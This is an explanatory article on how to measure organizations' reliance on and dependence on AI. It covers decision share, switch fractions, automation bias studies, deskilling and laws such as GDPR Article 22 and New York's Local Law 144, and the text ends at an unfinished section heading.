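# Measuring How Much Organizations Rely on AI, and Whether It Predicts Harm

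## Use, reliance and dependence: what is being measured

Organizations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how much they let it decide. In some, people consult the system and then do what they would have done anyway, while in others its output directly triggers a payment or a refusal, and no employee could still do the work by hand. Efforts to measure this difference are new and borrow from research on industrial automation and disasters. They aim to estimate deployment risk, the expected harm from a particular system in a particular use, which tests of the AI model alone mostly miss.

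Two insurers might license the same model but use it differently. One feeds it every claim, lets it set the payment on most of them, and has dismissed nearly all the assessors who used to set payments. The other has its own assessors decide claims and uses the model to draft the letters telling policyholders the outcome. A capability test, such as a benchmark, measures what a model can do regardless of who uses it, so it would give the same result for both companies and wouldn't help a regulator decide which to visit first.

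The pair is invented, but Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best described something close to it to a working group of US state insurance regulators in August 2026. According to the minutes from the regulators' association NAIC (2026), Imsirovic said that two companies can use the same AI tool, with similar controls, and end up with very different levels of risk, depending on how they build it into the business. Imsirovic also cited tests in which the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on simulated cyberattacks instead of 10 million. Performance rose by 59% with no retraining. So capability itself depends partly on how a company sets the model up, and Imsirovic said that approving a model may not be the same as approving a deployment.

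The staffing is also plausible. Rodriguez (2026), in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*, reports that postings for entry-level claims adjusters (the American term for assessors) have halved since early 2024. A fall in postings doesn't mean that insurers dismissed anyone, and the figure alone cannot show that AI caused the fall. But it is relevant to whether, in ten years, insurers will have people who can assess a claim unaided.

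### Where the lines fall

Use is the loosest term and means only that a person or program runs the system. An organization relies on an AI output when it lets the output determine what it does, so that a different output would have led to a different action. Dependence is reliance that the organization cannot withdraw without seriously reducing the quantity or quality of its work. Over-reliance means following AI output when one's own judgment or another method would have done better.

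All of these describe conduct, whereas trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that besides trusting a system, people follow it to save time or reduce their workload. An assessor with forty files left at five o'clock may accept the model's figure despite distrusting it, and a survey of attitudes would miss that reliance.

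Their definition of over-reliance differs a little from the one above. They count any case where a person accepts an incorrect output or delegates something inappropriately. That works well for a single bad answer but is too strict for an organization. If a model errs on 2% of claims, staff will accept some of those errors, but following the model is still the better policy if staff would have erred on 5%. The comparative definition handles this case, but it requires somebody to know how well the alternative would have done, which gets harder to find out once nobody does the work by hand.

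Over-reliance and dependence can occur separately. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers over-relied on the model but hardly depended on it, since they could have looked the cases up. By contrast, a payroll department that could no longer work out tax by hand depends on its software but is right to follow it.

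Heavy reliance is not a harm in itself. People who object to worrying about reliance on AI usually cite the calculator. An accounting office relies totally on its calculators, and most of its staff would struggle with long division on paper. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that this kind of skill loss is less worrying, because the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors typically have low stakes. The office also depends on calculators in general rather than on any particular one, because a replacement costs a few dollars and works the same way.

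They argue that the same exemption does not apply to language models, because the models are not yet reliably correct across everything people ask of them, and because people need the skills at stake (critical reasoning, judgment) to notice when the model is wrong. The first reason weakens as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that a better model's mistakes are also harder to catch, because its outputs look more convincing. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether errors become rarer faster than they become harder to see.

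Suppose an insurer puts an AI summary at the top of every claim file. Assessors have to open it to see the file, but they then read the documents and decide as before. Use is universal, but reliance is close to zero because a different summary would have changed few, if any, decisions. It may not be exactly zero, since language models also influence people through framing and wording, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, without making a recommendation that someone could accept or refuse. A summary that opens with the claimant's old back injury may shift decisions even among assessors who believe they ignore it.

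Operators use an alarm every day, even if it sounds only once in three years, because silence is also an output. On quiet days they leave the plant running because the alarm has not sounded, and they would have shut it down if it had. The alarm therefore only looks like the reverse case, in which a system is hardly used but everything depends on it. Counting only the times when operators acted on the alarm would leave out the quiet days and wrongly put reliance near zero. Similarly, when a fraud model flags one claim in a thousand, the insurer pays the other 999 because the model did not flag them. Any count of the decisions that AI settles has to include decisions like these.

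### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners have long dealt with a similar problem, since an earthquake of a given strength can flatten one city and do little damage in another. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a reference page on a United Nations platform, breaks risk down in the standard way, as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Hazard is the damaging event, including its severity and frequency. Exposure is the people and property in its way, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage. The UN's official definition, in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), adds capacity, the means a society has to manage the event and recover.

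Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply the scheme to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and illustrate it with a chemical plant. The owner can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. They also divide the product by the ability to cope, which corresponds to capacity in the UN definition. They warn that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the formula isn't meant for calculating a numerical risk.

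In an AI deployment, model error is the hazard. Decision share, the fraction of decisions that AI output settles, is the exposure. Lost skill adds to vulnerability, because people who can no longer do the task catch fewer errors. An organization with no fallback lacks capacity, because it cannot carry on without the system. A capability test provides evidence about the hazard, but not about exposure, vulnerability or capacity.

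Suppose each insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and the model gets 2% of them wrong. The insurer that has dismissed its assessors lets the model settle 80,000 claims, and 1,600 of those settlements are wrong. If the few remaining staff catch one in ten, 1,440 reach customers. The insurer that uses the model only to write letters gets no wrong settlements from it, but some of its letters misstate correct settlements.

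Halving the model's error rate would cut the heavy user's 1,440 to 720. Letting the model settle half as many claims would do the same, as would rehiring enough assessors to catch 55% of the errors. The arithmetic gives reliance no more weight than error. Which better predicts harm depends on how much each varies between deployments, which is an empirical question. In disaster research, hazard sometimes contributes most to risk. A drought analysis shown on PreventionWeb found that hazard was the main driver of risk in every scenario, although exposure and vulnerability contributed more in countries where the risk was rising.

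The calculation also leaves out outages, a separate hazard that a model's accuracy does not reduce. Lost skill makes outages worse too, because the people who might have caught the model's errors are the same people who would have to take over its work. The factors also affect each other. When a model becomes more accurate, a company may give it more claims, which leaves the staff less practice, so a lower hazard of errors can lead to greater exposure and vulnerability.

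### What a proxy has to do

Whether someone relied on an output depends on what would have happened had the output been different, which nobody can observe directly in ordinary work. Measuring reliance therefore requires a measurable proxy. A proxy is useful if it passes certain tests.

A measure of reliance should give roughly the same figure when two auditors examine the same claims department in the same month, or when one auditor returns a week later and nothing has changed. Statisticians call this reliability, a term that here describes the measure and not the AI.

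A measure should also be valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to. The rate at which staff agree with the AI is a poor measure of reliance, because assessors who agree with the model on 95% of claims may be following it or may be reaching the same answers on their own. Ibrahim and colleagues make this criticism of agreement measures, and describe how some researchers instead record people's initial answers and count how often they change them to match the AI's. This resolves the ambiguity in an experiment with a yes-or-no question, but it works much less well when somebody drafts a report with a chatbot over thirty exchanges, because there is no initial answer to compare.

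Finally, the measure should have predictive value, meaning that deployments that score higher should go on to cause more harm. Testing this requires data on outcomes, which few people have collected. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found that cases involving over-reliance made up a sustained share of the entries over the past decade. This is evidence that such failures happen, but it can't establish predictive value because the database leaves out deployments where people relied on AI just as heavily and nothing went wrong.

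The figures that companies have to hand are licence counts, active users and token consumption. These are very reliable, since a billing system will return the same number every time, but their validity is poor. *If Your AI Tools Disappeared Tomorrow, Would Anyone Notice?* (Barry, 2026) quotes Alastair Paterson, the head of Harmonic Security, who says that such metrics "measure adoption, not value". They do not measure reliance either. The letter-writing insurer may have two thousand licensed staff who open the tool every morning, while the other insurer may run its whole claims operation through one automated connection with no human users. A ranking by licences or active users would then put the two companies in the wrong order. Token consumption is no better as a measure, because a model can use thousands of tokens to polish a condolence letter and only a few to deny a claim.

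Official counts can also miss some use altogether. Barry reports Harmonic's finding that nearly two-thirds of employees' activity on personal AI accounts is business use, which no company licence covers. Harmonic suggests looking at the time people spend on each task, which is about 10 minutes for the enterprise version of Anthropic's Claude and 5.5 minutes for Google's Gemini Pro. Longer tasks may well be more deeply embedded in the work, but Barry concedes that they may also mean the tool is slow.

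Dustin Engel, a consultant whom Barry interviewed, proposes a test that comes closer to the definition of dependence. An organization would choose five to ten important workflows, run them without the tool for a set period, and measure the difference. If people ship the same work with only a small inconvenience, they were using the tool but did not depend on it. The test takes more work than reading a dashboard, and it provides little information about whether the AI's answers were any good.

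Regulators are also tentatively moving beyond measures of use. The draft questionnaire in the NAIC papers first asks insurers how many AI systems and models they run in each area of the business, which measures use. Later it asks whether there is a human in the loop, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. These questions come much closer to measuring reliance and dependence, but the answers are in prose and are hard to compare. "A human is in the loop" is also the answer Imsirovic hears most consistently when he asks about governance. He would rather see a case where an employee disputed the system's output and the outcome changed as a result.

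### Bainbridge's ironies

Concern about relying on automation is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem using examples such as chemical plants and flight decks. She argued that engineers who design automatic control regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. Mostly, the operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

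Taking over needs skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough only monitoring may now be inexperienced. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong already.

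Knowledge also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Monitoring an automated plant is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So the plant needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, but asks the operator to judge whether the computer has decided well. Bainbridge called this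 an impossible task. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may therefore require the greatest investment in training people.

Bainbridge argued mostly from cases and other people's studies, and did not measure how much skill operators lose or how fast. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review based on case studies from three domains, reports that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

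Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to an insurance office. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time, but struggled under time pressure. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while an assessor can often take days over a disputed claim. The point about knowledge does apply. Assessors who learned the trade on paper files may supervise a model very capably today, but the fall in junior postings that Rodriguez reports would mean fewer people learning enough to replace them.

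## Decision share: how much the AI settles

Suppose insurance clerks must either pay or refuse each of 1,000 claims, and they write down their answers before seeing the AI's. They agree with the AI on 900 claims and disagree on 100. After seeing the AI's answers, they switch to its answer on 50 of those 100 claims and keep their own on the other 50. They never change an answer that matches the AI's.

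A manager could report any of several percentages from this as the office's reliance on AI. Initial agreement is 90%. Final agreement is 95%, since 950 of the 1,000 final decisions match the AI's. The AI changed 5% of decisions (50 of 1,000). The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, is 50% (50 of 100).

The 90% measures how often the clerks and the AI agree when they work separately, before any reliance is possible. The 95% combines that agreement with deference to the AI. The 5% is the difference the AI made to customers. The 50% measures how often the clerks adopt the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which is when an observer can see reliance.

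Now suppose the office's software stores only the AI's recommendation and the decision that went out. The log would show 950 matches for this office, and it would show 950 matches for two offices that work quite differently:

| Clerks | Disagree at first | Switch to the AI | Final agreement | Decisions changed | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the example | 100 | 50 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
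| Who never give way | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Who nearly always give way | 500 | 450 | 95% | 45% | 90% |

Without the AI, the clerks who never defer to it would pay and refuse exactly the same claims, while the clerks who nearly always defer to it would decide 45% of theirs differently. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell which group of clerks it came from.

The clerk's initial answer is missing. Some experiments record this answer before showing the advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, calls this design the judge-advisor system.

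Asking for an initial answer takes time and changes what people do. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by having them decide first, and found less over-reliance than with ordinary explanations. So an insurer that asks for initial answers on one claim in fifty will probably measure less reliance than there is on the other forty-nine. A less intrusive method is to hide the recommendation on a random sample of claims and compare how often clerks pay with and without it. But this measures only the net effect. If 25 of the switches turned a refusal into a payment and 25 did the reverse, the payment rate would not change.

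### The claims nobody disputed

The AI settles a decision if a different output would have led to a different action, so strictly none of these percentages is the decision share. The AI settled the 50 claims on which clerks switched to its answer, since they would have kept their own answers if it had agreed with them, but not the 50 on which they disagreed with it and didn't switch. Whether it settled any of the 900 claims on which it and the clerks agreed depends on what the clerks would have done if it had contradicted them, which nobody tested.

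If the clerks would have given way as often as they did in the real disputes, the AI settled 450 of the 900, and the decision share is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The share falls to 5% if they would never have given way on the 900, and rises to 95% if they always would have. The true figure is probably below 50%, because the 900 include the easy claims, where clerks are most confident. But "the AI changed 5% of our decisions" is the lowest figure consistent with the data, and a company that wants to sound cautious has an incentive to quote it.

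The difference matters when the system breaks. The 5% fairly describes the AI's influence while it works as usual. But if a faulty update makes the AI refuse valid claims it used to pass, the damage depends on how many of those refusals the clerks let through, which the 5% doesn't measure. An auditor could measure this by planting wrong recommendations on straightforward claims and stopping the resulting decisions before they reach customers. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

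Past research gives some reason to expect bad results from such a test. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose between AI advisors, cites earlier work showing that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. A clerk who would have paid the claim anyway may not notice that the AI misread the policy. The misreading does no harm on that claim, but a clerk who misses it won't know that the AI might misread the policy on later claims.

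### Whether the clerks were right to switch

Whether a switch fraction of 50% is good or bad depends on which disputes the clerks switched in. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as "humans' ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act accordingly. Measuring that requires knowing the correct answers. Suppose a later review of the 100 disputed claims finds that the AI was right in 60. Each claim has only two possible answers, so the clerks' original answers were right in the other 40. The clerks switched in 40 of the 60 disputes where the AI was right, and in 10 of the 40 where it was wrong.

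Max Schemmer and colleagues derived two measures from a table of this kind, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out. Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, and asks how often the person switched:

40 ÷ 60 ≈ 67%

Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, and asks how often the person held firm. The clerks gave way in 10 of those 40 and held firm in 30:

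30 ÷ 40 = 75%

A clerk who always accepts the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who ignores the AI scores the reverse. Both scores are needed because their average would be 50% for either clerk. The calculation excludes the 900 claims on which the clerk and the AI agreed, including any on which they made the same mistake.

Schemmer and colleagues add the condition that the person and the AI together must do better than either would alone. The example meets it. On the disputed claims, the clerks alone would have got 40 right and the AI alone 60. Together they got 70 right, because the clerks correctly switched to the AI's answer on 40 claims and correctly kept their own on 30.

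Researchers disagree about how to classify cases where a person corrects a mistake by following the AI. Schemmer and colleagues count them as correct AI reliance. Under a rival framework, known as technology dominance, they are "beneficial over-reliance", because the AI's view prevailed over the person's. That framework also uses odds ratios instead of proportions. Two studies could therefore report very different amounts of over-reliance from the same data.

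Correct answers are also hard to get outside a laboratory. A refused claimant may appeal, and the appeal may show that the refusal was wrong. But not all claimants with a good case appeal, and nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received. An insurer that scores its clerks on appeals alone will therefore find some mistaken refusals and hardly any mistaken payments. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that for personal or moral advice, there may be no correct answer to score against.

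### What a sensible clerk could have known

Both of Schemmer's measures judge a clerk by how the claim turned out. But if an AI is right on 80% of claims of a certain type, and nothing in the file suggests that this one is an exception, a clerk who follows the AI has acted sensibly even when it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* for separating how often a person follows the AI from how well that person can tell one case from another. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation, and compare real people with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who faces the same task.

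The comparison can reverse the conclusion about the clerks. Suppose the 100 disputes are of two kinds, which anyone reading the files can tell apart. Seventy concern routine damage, and the AI is right in 56 of them. The other 30 depend on an unusual document that the AI handles badly, and it is right in only 4, which gives the same total of 60 as before. A rational clerk would follow the AI on the 70 routine disputes and ignore it on the other 30, and would get 56 + 26 = 82 right.

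The real clerks got 70 right. Their record is what one would expect if they had switched in 50 of the routine disputes, where the AI is right 40 times and wrong 10, and never in the unusual ones. In that case they sorted the disputes as well as the files allowed, and nobody limited to 50 switches could have expected to do better. The entire shortfall of 12 comes from switching too seldom.

Schemmer's measures would lead a manager to a different conclusion, that the clerks give way to the AI too often. Their relative self-reliance is 75%, meaning they gave way to a wrong AI in a quarter of the cases where they had been right. But the rational clerk would score only 65% (26 out of 40) on this measure, and 93% (56 out of 60) on relative AI reliance. Training the clerks to resist the AI more would raise their self-reliance but lower the number of claims they got right.

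The method requires knowing how much the files reveal. Researchers running an experiment often know this because they designed the task. An insurer would have to estimate it from past claims, probably with another model, and an insurer that can do that well might have good reason to use the estimate to decide the claims.

### When the answer is an amount

Clerks often have to settle on a sum, and people rarely adopt somebody else's figure whole. For numerical judgments researchers use the weight of advice:

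weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If an assessor estimates that repairing a flooded kitchen will cost $4,000, the AI suggests $6,000, and the assessor settles on $5,000, the weight is 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the assessor ignores the AI and 1 if the assessor copies it.

When the AI's figure equals the assessor's initial figure, the formula's denominator is zero and no weight can be calculated, so cases of agreement drop out again. When the two figures are close, small changes produce extreme weights. For example, an assessor who starts at $4,000, sees the AI's figure of $4,050 and rounds up to $4,100 has a weight of 2. Researchers usually cap or discard such cases, and their choice affects the average. The average also hides differences between assessors. A mean of 0.5 could come from a department where everyone splits the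 difference, or from one where half the staff copy the AI and the other half never look at it. If the AI made a systematic error, the department that splits the difference would pass half of that error on to every customer.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the measure to compare advice from machines and from people. In one experiment, participants guessed from a photograph how heavy a stranger was, then received a suggested figure. They gave that figure a weight of 0.45 if they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they believed it came from other people. Professional national security forecasters, who were also tested, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

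### Automation bias among professionals

Expertise doesn't always make people resist automated advice, however. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates instead of looking for and weighing evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the system didn't alert them (errors of omission).

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, so they were better prepared than most doctors who use a chatbot at work. Each worked through six written cases with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations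 for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap is an average that includes three cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

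This is good evidence that wrong advice misleads trained professionals, but weaker evidence about over-reliance in the comparative sense, because no group worked without AI. The physicians who received flawed advice might have scored higher or lower than 73.3% without it. We also can't calculate a switch fraction from the trial, because the physicians did not commit to a diagnosis before they saw the recommendation.

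In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists with different levels of experience classify 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82% and 46%. A department that tested its radiologists only with an accurate AI would therefore see little benefit from experience.

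Experiments like these include a lot of wrong advice so that they can produce a result within an afternoon. In an ordinary week, a clinician might see far less of it, and could either forget to look for errors or be more surprised by one. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to a hospital, and even less to an insurer. But they suggest that the earlier invented example, in which an insurer's staff caught one wrong settlement in ten, is not unrealistic.

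### What counts as one decision

The clerks' work divided neatly into claims, but most work has no such obvious unit, and the choice of unit can move a figure from one end of the scale to the other. In October 2026 the news site Decrypt reported, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, while about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives more exact figures for September. AI completed 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests, the bundles of changes that engineers submit to the shared codebase, went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% needed people to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite core parts.

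Someone could describe the same laboratory as 91% or 12% reliant on AI and quote the figures correctly either way, because the 91.3% concerns how much of the typing the AI did and the 11.9% concerns how much direction it needed. The three-round cutoff is also a choice, and moving it to five would raise the share that counts as autonomous without any change in how the engineers work.

Neither figure measures the decision share, because the decision that matters to users of the software is whether to merge the code. An engineer could instruct an AI through ten rounds and then merge the result unread, or might write one line of instruction and spend two days checking the outcome. *Coding Agents*, from Amplifying, which tracks AI coding agents, comes closer to measuring it. Of 230 agent-written merge requests that went into established public projects in about a month of 2026, 44.3% had no human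 reviewer on record. The share with a reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The gap may reflect which projects use which agent more than the agents themselves, and a recorded reviewer may have only clicked a button.

Figures for the software industry as a whole vary for similar reasons. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the figure was 25% in October 2024, and engineers review the code afterwards. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

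*AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, from the analytics firm DX, reports an earlier figure of 27.4%, counting only code that AI generated and no person substantially rewrote. The figure is based on developers' own reports, and DX warns that developers may overlook fully automated work, or exaggerate their AI use where managers treat it as a sign of performance. These percentages cover different companies and periods and use different definitions, so ranking them would be a mistake. The term "significantly assisted" is itself broad, and could include anything from a suggested variable name to a finished program.

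The same problem arises in claims. The heavy user in the earlier example lets its model settle 80,000 of 100,000 claims, a decision share of 80%. If those claims average $1,000 and the 20,000 that people handle average $16,000, the model settles $80 million of the $400 million total, or 20% of the money. A regulator worried about the insurer's solvency would care more about the share of money, while one worried about unfair treatment of customers would care more about the share of claims.

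Handling a single claim involves deciding whether to investigate, whether the policy covers the loss and how much to pay. If the AI only decides which files go to an investigator, and people make every payment decision, the official decision share could be zero, even though a claimant whose file the AI sent to an investigator may wait six months for a cheque. It is safest to report a separate share for each type of decision, with the unit stated, and not to add the shares together.

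### Laws that turn on decision share

Whether some laws apply already depends on how much of a decision an automated output determines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but the organization must then let them request human intervention and contest the outcome.

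A company cannot get around the word "solely" just by having an employee approve every output. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an employee who routinely applies the machine's result, with no real influence on it, does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the terms of the worked example, a switch fraction of 100% would be strong evidence that the human involvement was nominal, but the guidance gives no percentage at which involvement becomes real.

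The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and how scoring works in general, but not what went into the calculation, and argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

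Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated, leaving the applicant unprotected. The ruling therefore applies to whoever produced the output that settled the matter, even if another organization formally made the decision.

"Draws strongly" is a test of reliance, but the evidence behind it was a rate of final agreement, which is a weaker kind of evidence. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. That could happen at a bank whose officers follow the score, or at one whose officers would have refused nearly all the same people after reading their bank statements. A log of the officers' initial judgments could distinguish the two, though a bank that keeps one may be creating evidence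 against itself.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. These duties apply only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules count a tool's score or recommendation as doing so when the employer

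- relies on it alone,
- gives it more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Both the formula and the facts leave employers considerable discretion. A company could weight the AI's score at 33%, the interview at 34% and the application form at 33%, and conclude that the law doesn't apply. If recruiters then interview only the 50 highest-scoring candidates out of 1,000, the AI's score determines 950 rejections before any interview takes place. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts certain systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

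In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. An employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool has too little influence on decisions for the law to apply, or might be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance."

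They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and US employment practice often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may really have produced such even results, but employers with worse results also had an incentive to reconsider whether the law covered their tool.

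In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential instances among the same companies. Employers' private judgments about scope therefore can't explain all of the low compliance, since a careful reviewer could see some of it. But this kind of review works best on companies that have disclosed something, and is least likely to catch an employer that uses an influential tool, has decided that the tool isn't influential and has posted nothing. To catch that employer, an auditor would need to see how recruiters' decisions change with the tool's score.

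### What financial firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate finance in the UK, ask firms how much autonomy they give their AI systems. They published their latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks as well as produce text.

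Of those 105 firms, 80% used agents to support people's decisions, 46% had agents that could act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. The categories overlap because one firm can run many agents. No more than 9% of firms expected that within a year they would let agents take actions such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

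The previous survey, from 2024, also produced a figure of 2%, but the two surveys can't show whether AI settles more financial decisions than it did two years ago, because they measure different things. The 2024 figure is the share of use cases that involved fully autonomous decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only their agents. In 2024, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions itself and left critical or ambiguous ones to people.

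They do suggest that the question is getting harder to answer. In the 2024 edition of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, foundation models (large general-purpose models) made up 17% of use cases. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. The categories don't match exactly, but the direction is clear enough. A researcher can count how often loan officers switch to a credit model's score, but when a language model drafts a memo for the credit committee, there is again no initial answer to compare with the final one.

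The survey also relies on firms to classify themselves, a weakness it shares with Local Law 144. Firms report what an agent is permitted to do, which is easy to look up but is a poor guide to decision share. A broadly autonomous agent might only book meeting rooms, while a "decision support" tool might effectively decide every mortgage application because staff have not rejected its recommendations for months. In the full survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. Many of the others probably do not know how often their staff overrule the AI.

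## Skill loss in individual workers

An organization may know how often its staff overrule the AI but not how well they would work without it. Skill atrophy, or deskilling, is a decline in people's unaided performance caused by leaving the task to a machine. It can only happen to people who once had the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, likewise defines deskilling as the loss through disuse of a skill the learner once had. Novices who never learn the task because a machine does it are a separate problem, which concerns the organization more than the individual.

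### Telling lost skill from other causes

Suppose an insurer's assessors got 5% of claims wrong before the AI arrived. Two years later, the insurer switches the AI off for a day, and the assessors get 8% wrong. They may have lost skill, but they may also have tried less hard because they were used to the AI checking the file. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes randomized experiments by Liu and colleagues in mathematics and reading. After brief help from AI, people who then worked without it gave up sooner and did worse. Skills don't fade that quickly, so the cause must have been effort or attention.

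The claims may also have been harder that day, for instance after a storm flooded half a town. Or the assessors may have dropped part of the skill on purpose. There is little point in memorizing the price of roof tiles if the AI looks it up. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation", meaning that people practise less what a tool reliably does for them and focus on other parts of the job. They think it becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or misleading. A test score can't show whether people gave up a skill deliberately or lost it unintentionally, so the organization has to decide beforehand which skills it wants people to keep.

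To isolate atrophy, a researcher would measure unaided performance on comparable cases before the tool arrived and again afterwards, and do the same for a comparison group that never had the tool. The estimate is then:

(after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without the tool)

If errors rose from 5% to 8% among assessors who had the AI, and from 5% to 6% at a branch that never had it, the AI accounts for 2 of the 3 points. The subtraction removes the effect of harder claims or new rules, provided they affected both groups equally. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions a study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy just after using AI fell over several weeks. Without a no-AI group, nobody can tell how much of that fall the AI caused.

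The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of lower effort, since only the assessors who had the AI would have become used to its help. Leaving the tool off for longer can help distinguish lower effort from lost skill. If the assessors are back to 5% by the second morning, they had forgotten nothing, whereas a recovery that takes months of practice would suggest that they were relearning the job.

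### Four clinics in Poland

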